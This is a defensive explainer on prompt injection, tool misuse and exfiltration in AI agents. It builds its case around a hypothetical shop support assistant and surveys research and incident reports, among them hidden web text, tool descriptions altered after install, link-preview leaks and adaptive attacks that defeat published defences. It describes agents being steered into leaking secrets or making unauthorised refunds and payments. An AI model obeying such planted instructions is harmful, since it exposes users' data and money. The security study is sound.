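# Prompt injection, tool misuse and secret leakage in AI applications

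## How an AI application works and how it is attacked

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to text. An attacker gets text into the model's input that makes the model act against the intent of the developer or the user. In a plain chatbot, the worst result is usually a strange answer. But many applications now let a model search databases, move money or send messages on someone's behalf, and an attacker can use the same method there to steal funds, passwords or customer records.

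An AI application is mostly ordinary software. It gathers text from several places, sends it to a model, which another company often hosts, and acts on the model's output. For example, a hypothetical shop might have a support assistant that reads customers' tickets, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends email, all of which are common features.

### One request from start to finish

A customer logs in and writes a ticket saying that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. The application first assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model gets for one response. The *system prompt* comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, which might limit the assistant to questions about orders and set out when a refund is due. Descriptions of the available tools come next, followed by the user message, which here is the ticket. The application also searches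 the shop's help pages and product reviews for passages that look relevant and adds them to the context, a step called retrieval.

The model outputs only text and has no direct access to the order database or to payments. To use either, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and the values to use, such as an order lookup with the kettle's order number. Ordinary software receives the request, logs in to the database with the shop's password and runs the query. The software adds the result, including the price, the delivery address and any note the courier left, to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The model may then make another tool call to refund $40, and a third to email the customer. A model that makes tool calls in a loop until it finishes a task is called an *agent*, so the support assistant is a small agent.

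After the customer gets her answer, the application writes a log entry. Developers often keep a full *trace*, a step-by-step record of the request's prompts, answers and tool results, because without it they would struggle to find out why a refund went wrong. The trace may also contain any password that passed through the request.

The loop matters because the courier's note is in the same context as the shop's refund policy by the time the model writes the refund call. No software has yet determined which of the two should count as an instruction.

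### Injection, tool misuse and exfiltration

*Untrusted content* is any text in the context that someone other than the developer or the authorised user could have written. Prompt injection is *direct* if the user types it and *indirect* if it arrives in content that the model reads. A customer who fills her ticket with instructions to raise the refund is attempting a direct injection. If an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the day's tickets, the employee is the user, and the same instructions are an indirect injection.

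More people can carry out indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the places where planting text is enough for an attack: a web page, an email, a document, a database record or another program's response. For the shop, the possible attackers include anyone who can post a product review or write to the support address.

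What the attacker gains depends on the tools. *Tool misuse* is the use of a permitted tool for a purpose, or with values, that nobody authorised, such as a $400 refund for a $40 kettle or a refund on a stranger's order. The call looks normal, and the assistant has permission to make refunds. An attacker can also steal information. A *secret* is a value that grants access, such as a password or an API key, which is the password that one program presents to another. Customers' addresses and order histories grant no access, so they count as private data. *Exfiltration* is the movement of secrets or private data to someone not entitled to them. The email tool is the obvious route out of the shop's systems, but data can also leave through an answer, a log or a network connection.

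*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported findings from the security company Bitsight that stolen keys for AI services power an autonomous hacking tool sold in criminal forums. The key the shop uses to pay for its own model is therefore worth stealing, even for an attacker with no interest in the shop itself.

Willison (2022) introduced the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, received a text to translate and followed an instruction inside it. Willison pointed out that developers were building products that joined their own instructions and a user's text in one string. He took the name from SQL injection, an attack in which a user types database commands into a form field and poorly written software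 runs them. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's values to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but in April 2023 he added that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs, in which instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of input.

In Goodside's examples, the attacker was also the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions where an application will retrieve them. They tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they had built with GPT-4. When Bing Chat was open in a browser's sidebar, text that the user couldn't see on the current web page could affect the model. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted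 text to running a stranger's program. They also described a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and emails it out, much as could happen in the shop. Their demonstrations were qualitative. They showed that the attack was possible on products of the time, but not how often it would work.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, named the underlying problem decades before language models. It tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. Tymshare had given this one permission to write files in its home directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of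 them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. The user had no right to the billing file, the compiler had that right for another purpose, and the system could not record whom the compiler was acting for at any given moment. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

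Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would keep a token for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would have to supply a token for the destination. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. Tymshare's rules about file names had worked badly by comparison. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

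The support assistant is the same kind of deputy. It can issue refunds with the shop's authority, and customers cannot. When a ticket steers it into refunding an order that the sender never placed, the payment company receives a valid request from the shop. The shop is worse off than Tymshare in one respect, because the text of a ticket can influence which tools the model calls, with what values and in what order. A Tymshare user could choose only a file name, and fixed code decided what to do with it.

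### How common the attacks are

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP (2026) dates the release of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* to 3 August, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives 4 August. The ranking is as follows.

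| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching people through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Damaging actions by a model with too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Flawed or tampered models, data and components from third parties |
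| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Corrupted data that alters how a model behaves |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests that run up excessive computing costs |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that people or software act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and similar text |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search index behind retrieval |
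| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Model output that other software uses without checks |

Excessive agency, the entry closest to tool misuse, climbed further than any other except unbounded consumption. The eighth entry was called "system prompt leakage" in 2025. According to SC Media, OWASP now advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the hidden context, and therefore not to store credentials there.

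Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also consulted incident records. Its announcement of 2 September gave the number of incidents only as "thousands" (OWASP, 2026). The security vendor Invicti, describing the full document in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), gives the exact figures as 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, gave ReversingLabs the same two numbers and said the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Invicti also reports that the practitioners' vote received three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter.

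On incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. It ranks first because the people who defend these systems voted it there, and the incident record does not support that ranking. OWASP's explanation, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, is that teams fight injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences work. The data do not establish this, because the count would also be low if criminals had seldom tried injection, or if the people who file reports tend to record the leaked data and leave out the injected text that caused the leak. The last possibility deserves some weight, because the vote and the incidents agree closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, the two categories that cover the consequences of an injection.

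Direct searches for planted text avoid some of this trouble. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, ran one of the first large-scale searches, covering 1.2 billion web addresses from the public archive Common Crawl. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news stories about the attack. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Querying two other search services for the phrases brought the total to some 15,400. Site owners had written four in five of the Common Crawl cases. Across the whole collection, common aims were to protect content from AI systems, expose automated visitors or improve a reputation, and most injections did not resemble theft. Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages containing such text, in 5,200 trials. Smaller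 models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structural markup.

Those rates are for prompt injections found on the web, where 54 templates account for 95% of cases. Attacks that researchers design to succeed work far more often. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites success rates above 60% in tests of leading models with several tools, and of 50–80% against commercial coding agents.

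A web-wide average is also a poor guide for the shop, because hardly anyone who writes a web page wants something from a support assistant. Job applicants are a better comparison because, like people who write support tickets, they stand to gain from the reader's decision and may well guess that the reader is a machine. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined about 200,000 real resumes that the recruitment company hireEZ had collected over several years. Roughly 1% contained hidden injections, about a thousand times the rate for web pages, although the two studies used different detection methods. The share had risen noticeably in the last year or two. More than 90% of the injected texts contained no explicit instruction, so a search for telltale phrases would probably have missed most of them, and the web count is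 best read as a minimum.

Criminal use of prompt injection is visible but still crude. Google's scan of Common Crawl, published in April 2026, found mainly pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away. Attempts to steal data were few and unsophisticated, but Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam page with hidden text meant to get its advertisement past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a reviewer in actual use. Attacks found later were aimed more directly at money and keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covered one text meant to obtain an API key and another meant to trigger a $5,000 payment.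 Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that by July 2026 sellers on underground forums were offering tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with injections inside, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Such an invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the calendar will then process the text. Proofpoint calls these methods experimental, even though it sells email security and has a commercial interest in the threat. Its researchers suspect that most criminals have had little reason to switch to them because deceiving people still works so well.

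## Listing what the application reads, holds and can send

Before choosing protections, a developer needs to know which parts of the context an attacker could write and what the model could do in response. An inventory of the application has four lists: every source of text and who can write to it, every secret and store of private data the application can access, every tool and what it can change, and every way data can leave the system.

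Many companies already have parts of such an inventory. In *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, Stevens (2026) described an agent, typical of his consultancy's client work, that reads tickets, queries a database and sends email. Each tool in such a system usually has an owner and an access review, but often nobody is responsible for how the tools connect, even though a customer's ticket can influence what the agent looks up and where it sends the result.

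### The four lists

For the shop's support assistant, the inventory might look like this.

| List | Entry | What to note |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of text | System prompt, tool descriptions, help pages | The shop writes them |
| | Tickets | Anyone can write to the support address |
| | Product reviews | Any reviewer can write them |
| | Order records | Software fills in most fields, but customers type names and addresses, and couriers add notes |
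| Secrets and private data | Database password | Opens every customer's orders |
| | Payment key | Moves the shop's money |
| | Email password | Sends mail in the shop's name |
| | Model API key | Runs up charges on the shop's account |
| | Addresses and order histories | Cover all customers |
| Tools | Order lookup | Changes nothing, but brings private data into the context |
| | Refund | Pays out money |
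| | Email | Sends any text to any address |
| Ways out | Answers and emails | Reach customers, including dishonest ones |
| | Links and images in messages | Contact whatever server they name when someone opens them |
| | Traces | Reach the shop's engineers and any outside logging company |
| | Requests to the model | Reach the company that hosts it |
| | Other network connections | Reach any server that the shop's machines can contact |

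The order records are easy to misjudge because the shop owns the database but outsiders wrote some of the text in it. Stevens likewise marks customer-written database fields as an entry point for untrusted text.

The list includes passwords and keys because the software that runs the tools holds them, even though the model does not need to see them. Stevens assumes that any code in the agent's process can use every credential the agent holds, which is a sensible default until someone shows otherwise.

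The entry for a tool should record what its permissions allow, which may be more than the developer intends. Stevens's agent queries Google's BigQuery database through a connection that offers six tools, one of which can change data. The agent is meant to use a read-only tool, and account permissions are needed to stop it from using the one that can change data.

### From a source to a way out

The next step is to connect the lists. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes source-sink analysis, a method from ordinary security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party.

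In ordinary software, an engineer can follow a value through the code and see where it ends up. A model breaks the trail, because any text in the context may affect any later tool call. The cautious assumption is that every source leads to every sink available in the same session. At least four paths through the shop's assistant deserve attention:

- A ticket steers the model into looking up a stranger's order and putting the address in its reply. The attacker is the customer, so the reply delivers the data.
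- A product review with an injection in it turns up when someone else asks a question. The reply goes to that other customer, so the attacker needs a link or image in it that contacts a server of their own.
- A ticket leads to a refund that the shop does not owe. No data leaves, but money does.
- An employee asks for a summary of the day's tickets, which puts one attacker's text in the same context as many customers' complaints.

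A limit that closes one path can leave another open. Restricting the email tool to the customer who opened the ticket doesn't help on the first path, where that customer is the attacker. Restricting the order lookup to the customer's own orders does. But it doesn't help on the review path, where the data at risk is the innocent customer's own. To close that path, the shop would have to remove links and images from replies. None of these measures affects refunds. OpenAI compares an agent to a human support worker. A company expects some customers to mislead its support workers, so it caps their refunds with fixed software.

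Software can do part of the tracing. Many applications now connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) presents a program that traces data through these servers' code, both from incoming requests to sensitive operations and from outside or internal data back to the model. It found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in a benchmark. Across 15,452 real servers, the researchers confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers (about 0.6%). But the model's choice of the next tool isn't in any server's code, so servers that each pass this analysis can still be dangerous in combination.

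### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a short test for such combinations. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

The support assistant has all three. It reads order records and tickets, and it sends email.

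Willison recommends removing one of the three. The assistant could do without private data and answer only from public help pages, or it could avoid untrusted content by not reading tickets, though that would defeat its purpose. He thinks restricting the ways data can leave is generally easiest, and vendors' behaviour supports this. He listed 17 products with reported weaknesses of this type, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to three cases in the weeks before he wrote. The vendors fixed almost all of the weaknesses promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left.

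OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, lets users limit outbound network requests. Willison welcomed it because it blocks requests using fixed rules and doesn't rely on a model's judgment. He added that its existence implies weaker protection in ChatGPT's default settings. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection can still reach ChatGPT in this mode and make an answer wrong.

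A company that combines tools from several suppliers has to close the gap itself. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how easily a combination of tools completes the trifecta. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers, used a language model to sort them by capability, ran the suspicious ones and checked the results by hand. They confirmed that 1,062 tools could do at least one of three things: bring in outside text, reach private data or send data over the network. Only two tools could do all three, and 98% of the 1,062 could do exactly one. A reviewer who checked each tool separately for the full trifecta would therefore reject almost none, but an agent with one tool of each type would still be exposed.

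### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft of data, so a wrongful refund falls outside it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
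- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

A session here means one continuous context, and "change state" means any action that alters something, such as making a payment or deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not act autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must have "another reliable means of validation".

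Some designs satisfy one rule but break the other. If the shop's assistant read tickets, checked orders and issued refunds but sent no messages, it would pass Willison's test but fail Meta's because a refund changes state. The full assistant fails both. The shop can run it within Meta's limit in three ways.

| Property removed | What the assistant becomes | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
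| A, untrustworthy inputs | A tool for staff that reads only text the shop wrote | Little, provided that nobody overlooks the customer-written fields in order records |
| B, sensitive systems and private data | A public help desk with no access to orders or payments | Produce wrong or embarrassing answers |
| C, changes and communication | An assistant that drafts replies and refunds for an employee to approve | Mislead the employee |

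Meta also treats an email agent as lacking property C if the agent can write only to trusted recipients. This doesn't help the shop, because its recipients are the same people who write the tickets. Meta lets an agent change its properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet first, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

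### Objections and replies

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised Meta's rule for covering more than exfiltration, but objected that its diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy input together with the power to change state. An agent with those two properties can do damage without touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the remaining property, B, covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

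Ayzenberg's reply preserves the rule but makes the result depend on which systems the developer considers sensitive. A payment system obviously qualifies, but an agent's own memory is a harder case. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, draws on a Microsoft analysis of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that keeps notes in files. An attacker who gets the agent to alter those files can make an attack survive a restart. The Rule of Two applies per session, and a new session isn't clean if the agent starts by reading notes that an attacker influenced in the previous one. The inventory should list such a memory file twice, as something the agent can change and as a source of text.

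Human approval is the weakest part of the rule. Meta itself warns that users may confirm a warning blindly. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Willison reported that only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that auto mode, in which software makes these decisions, would have blocked 89%. An employee who approves refunds all day may be no more alert than the testers.

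Anthropic's other result from the same month challenges the need for either rule. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 injection attempts based on 72 scenarios against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested that "defeating the lethal trifecta" would have been a good title for the announcement. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any such check could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.4% could still have produced no successes, and attempts that repeat 72 scenarios provide less evidence than independent ones. The result is strong evidence of progress for coding agents, but it may not apply to a shop with other tools and perhaps another model. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved,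 OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel was still calling injection an "unresolved problem" in June.

The opposite complaint is that the Rule of Two forbids what people most want from agents. Meta conceded in 2025 that the rule would fit some popular uses badly, such as background work in which approvals would be disruptive. In September 2026, it launched an agent for this kind of use. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a personal agent that can read its owner's inbox, hold private files and work unattended. Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. The agent never sees real credentials, and all its contact with the outside world passes through a separate control that it cannot override. That control could count as the "reliable means of validation" that the rule allows. Meta evidently doesn't consider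 the control flawless, because it offers up to $130,000 for a successful injection that affects a single user.

### What an inventory misses

Both rules can give false reassurance if the inventory is incomplete. The gaps appear when a developer compares the lists with the running system.

Lists of secrets often omit environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Developers often store keys in them. A program normally passes its variables to any program it launches, so the shop's help-page search might receive the payment key even though nobody decided to give it one. Zhao and colleagues counted environment variables among the sensitive data when they tested what tools could access. Listing the names of the variables that each running tool has received would show what the list of secrets is missing.

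Other gaps lie in software that the developer didn't write. Chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch any link posted in a conversation to show a preview. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, passed on a warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger that an injected chatbot could leak data this way. Nobody has to click the link, because fetching the preview contacts the attacker's server. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* later reported that OpenClaw was vulnerable to this kind of leak by default when used through Telegram. If the shop's assistant posted difficult tickets to a staff channel, the channel would need its own row in the table. Slack lets the sending application turn previews off.

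Some ways out have harmless names. Willison collected several:

- Notion's search tool accepted full web addresses, so a "search" could carry customer data to an outside server.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and images in those emails could leak data when the user opened them.
- Salesforce allowed images only from trusted sites, but one domain on its list had expired, and researchers registered it.

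In each case, the developer would have been more likely to spot the problem after listing the servers an action could contact, along with who controlled each one. Restrictions on network access can then limit the action to the servers on that list.

The inventory also goes out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued with five other cyber agencies and covering five countries in all, tells organisations to establish "ongoing visibility" of their agents. A new tool is a reason to redo the lists, since it may give an agent the one property it lacked. Existing tools can change too. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which an MCP server that claimed to offer random facts changed its tool description after installation. The new text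 made the agent use a separate WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, to send the user's message history to a stranger. The table above records tool descriptions as the shop's own text, which would be wrong as soon as the shop connected an outside tool.

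## Filtering the text that reaches the model

Once developers have inventoried the text an attacker could write, they can try to clean or reject it before the model reads it. Web developers have checked form fields this way for decades. Some of their methods also work for model input, but the one that finally dealt with SQL injection does not.

### Why models have no parameterised query

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. When a shop's website looks up a customer by surname, the program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database determines which operation to perform. The program sends the surname separately, and the database uses it only to fill the placeholder. If a visitor enters an SQL command as a surname, the database searches for a customer with that surname instead of running the command.

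In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because security staff who know SQL injection tend to expect a similar fix. But a model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Chat systems put markers between the system prompt, the user's message and the tool results. These markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model takes them into account only because of its training, with nothing in its design to guarantee that it will.

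David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could have fixed its compiler with capabilities, but he thinks developers can only make prompt injection rarer and less harmful. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few of their owners had protected.

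Blocking known bad phrases is another web security practice that transfers badly to language models. An attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways or give no explicit instruction at all, as most of the job applicants who hid injections in their resumes did.

### Cleaning text without judging its meaning

Four steps take little effort and don't require the application to judge whether a text is hostile. The first is to label each piece of text with its origin when it enters the application. A label doesn't stop an attack on its own, but the software can use it to identify text that needs further checks, and later controls can use it to decide what the assistant may do after reading text from a stranger. Most of the work is in keeping the labels accurate. The shop would need a label for each field of an order record, since software wrote the price and a courier wrote the note. A model's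 summary of a ticket should also carry the ticket's label, because an injection in the ticket can influence the summary.

An application can also limit the type and length of its inputs. If an order number must consist of eight digits, it can't contain an instruction. Tickets are harder to restrict, because customers need to describe their problems in their own words, and malicious tickets have the same format as legitimate ones. A maximum length keeps out very long attacks but also cuts off some customers with complicated complaints.

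Software can also discard text that a human reader would not see. This stops attacks that depend on a person overlooking them, such as the invisible text on web pages that affected Bing Chat in 2023. It may also remove useful material, such as the image descriptions that blind visitors rely on. It does little for the shop's tickets, because a customer has no reason to hide an injection if the assistant is the first to read it. Flattening every page to plain text may also remove cues that help the model resist injections, since the smaller models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed injections more often when a page had lost its structural markup.

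The most effective of these steps is to pass on only the fields that the task needs. The shop could replace the free-text refund request with a form that asks for an order number and a reason from a menu, so the model never sees the customer's prose. An attacker could still choose a false reason, but could not add instructions. The form would work badly for customers whose problem isn't on the menu, such as someone whose kettle gave her an electric shock. Alternatively, a model can extract the fields from an ordinary ticket. An injection could make it extract a wrong value, but ordinary software can still reject any value that isn't an order number or a menu item. Some agent designs extend this restriction to everything that untrusted text can influence.

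### Injection classifiers and the base rate

For free text that the assistant has to read, a developer can add an *injection classifier*, a model that scores how closely a text resembles an attack. Developers usually train a small model for this on harmless text and known injections. The application blocks or sets aside any text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless text.

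An accurate classifier can still produce mostly false alarms when hostile documents are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 documents are hostile, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents will flag 95 hostile documents and 9,999 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

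Fewer than 1% of the flagged documents contain attacks. An employee who spent one minute on each flagged document would need 168 hours, or about a month of full-time work, to find 95 attacks. Automatic blocking would avoid this work, but it would also block 9,999 clean documents. For even half of the flagged documents to contain attacks, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 10,500.

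The same filter would suit a recruiter much better. Roughly 1% of the resumes in the study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues contained injections. At that rate, a million resumes would include 10,000 with injections. The filter would flag 9,500 of these and 9,900 clean resumes, so about half of its alarms would be genuine, but it would miss 500 attacks. Buyers can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figures unless they have estimated how common attacks are in their own documents.

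The calculation also assumes that each attacker sends only one document. If each new version of an attack has a 5% chance of passing the filter, and the chances are independent, an attacker who sends ten versions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The odds improve if the attacker can learn from earlier failures what the filter looks for.

Some classifiers do far better in favourable conditions. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, only to decide whether a web page contained an instruction to pass on a secret. It flagged all 80 hostile pages and none of the clean ones. Rahman and Kim treat this result as an upper bound, because their instructions told the classifier which behaviour to look for and nobody had written the pages to deceive it. Such a classifier also requires an extra model call for every document, which adds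 expense and delay.

### Marking untrusted text and training models to resist it

The remaining steps aim to change how the model responds to an injection that reaches it. *Marking* uses delimiters to separate the developer's and user's instructions from other text in the context, and the developer explains the delimiters in the system prompt. David C notes that Microsoft found several forms of marking that make injection harder, and that even simple tags around outside text can help. A related method, *prompt sandwiching*, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model is less likely to lose track of it. Both methods add only a little text to each request, and they mainly stop attacks in which the model mistakes a document for a message from its user.

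The model's developer can also train it on many examples in which a document contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. Some versions of this method also give untrusted text a separate input channel, which is the closest current models come to a parameterised query. The model still has to learn to ignore instructions in that channel, and it can fail. Training is expensive, and a shop that uses a hosted model usually cannot do it. The shop can only choose a model that resists injection well, perhaps at a higher price per request.

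### Tests against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful content from a model. Most of the defences' creators had tested them against fixed collections of known attacks, but this study let the attackers adapt to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

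The attacks all repeated the same cycle of proposing a text, trying it on the defended system, scoring the result and using the best attempts to write new ones. In one version, a language model proposed the changes and software kept the most promising texts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model further based on its scores. They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents by hand. They tested agents on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates workplace and travel tools.

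The automated attacks on the ten injection defences gave these results.

| Defence | How it works | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell instructions from data | Above 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Success in every case tested |
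| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% success for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

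AgentDojo's old, ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. But on a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human contestants together succeeded in every scenario. Contestants earned more points for shorter texts, so a length limit would probably not have hindered them for long.

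The test design favoured the attacker, because the researchers put no tight limit on computing power and gave the automated search each classifier's confidence score, which a customer of the shop would never see. The percentages also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. The main finding still holds, because a defence that fails under such conditions cannot be the only protection for a payment system. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem either. Many successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile, and a classifier strict enough to stop them would also have flagged far more harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of the injections found on the web so far.

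Rahman and Kim showed that an attacker may not need much computing power. They gave an agent a fake secret and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent could also send data to other servers, though no data left the machine during the test. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret after reading a clean page and leaked it after reading a hostile one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, leaked nothing in response to ten obvious types of injection. When the researchers reworded a single type without changing what it asked for, the model leaked the secret in 40% of trials, and in every trial for two of the wordings. An attacker who tried three wordings of one such attack had about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

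GPT-4o apparently took the reworded instruction for part of its task. The rule telling it to keep the secret confidential gave little protection, since removing it raised the leak rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%. A much broader rule, which banned sending the secret in any form, reduced leaks to 0 in 120 trials. But when the rule listed the forbidden actions without the general ban, the model leaked the secret in 39 of 80 trials. A developer who relies on such a rule therefore depends on its wording to cover new attacks.

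Rahman and Kim then tested defences on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The reworded attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time with no defence, 38.8% with a separate channel for untrusted text, and 32.5% with SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist injection. These figures do not show that the defences made matters worse, because each comes from a single run, and identical tests elsewhere in the study produced 51 leaks in 160 trials once and 64 another time. SecAlign ignored a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the unprotected model obeyed it every time. But SecAlign's training did not carry over to an agent guarding a secret, which its creators had not trained it to do. The two defences that brought the success rate to zero did not depend on recognising an attack. One restricted where data could go, and the other kept the secret away from the part of the system that read the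 page.

### What model developers report now

The models in both papers are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones resist injection much better in their developers' own tests. Developers publish many of these results in *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a model before release.

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others, so an average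 over all of them is of little use for estimating the risk to a particular application.

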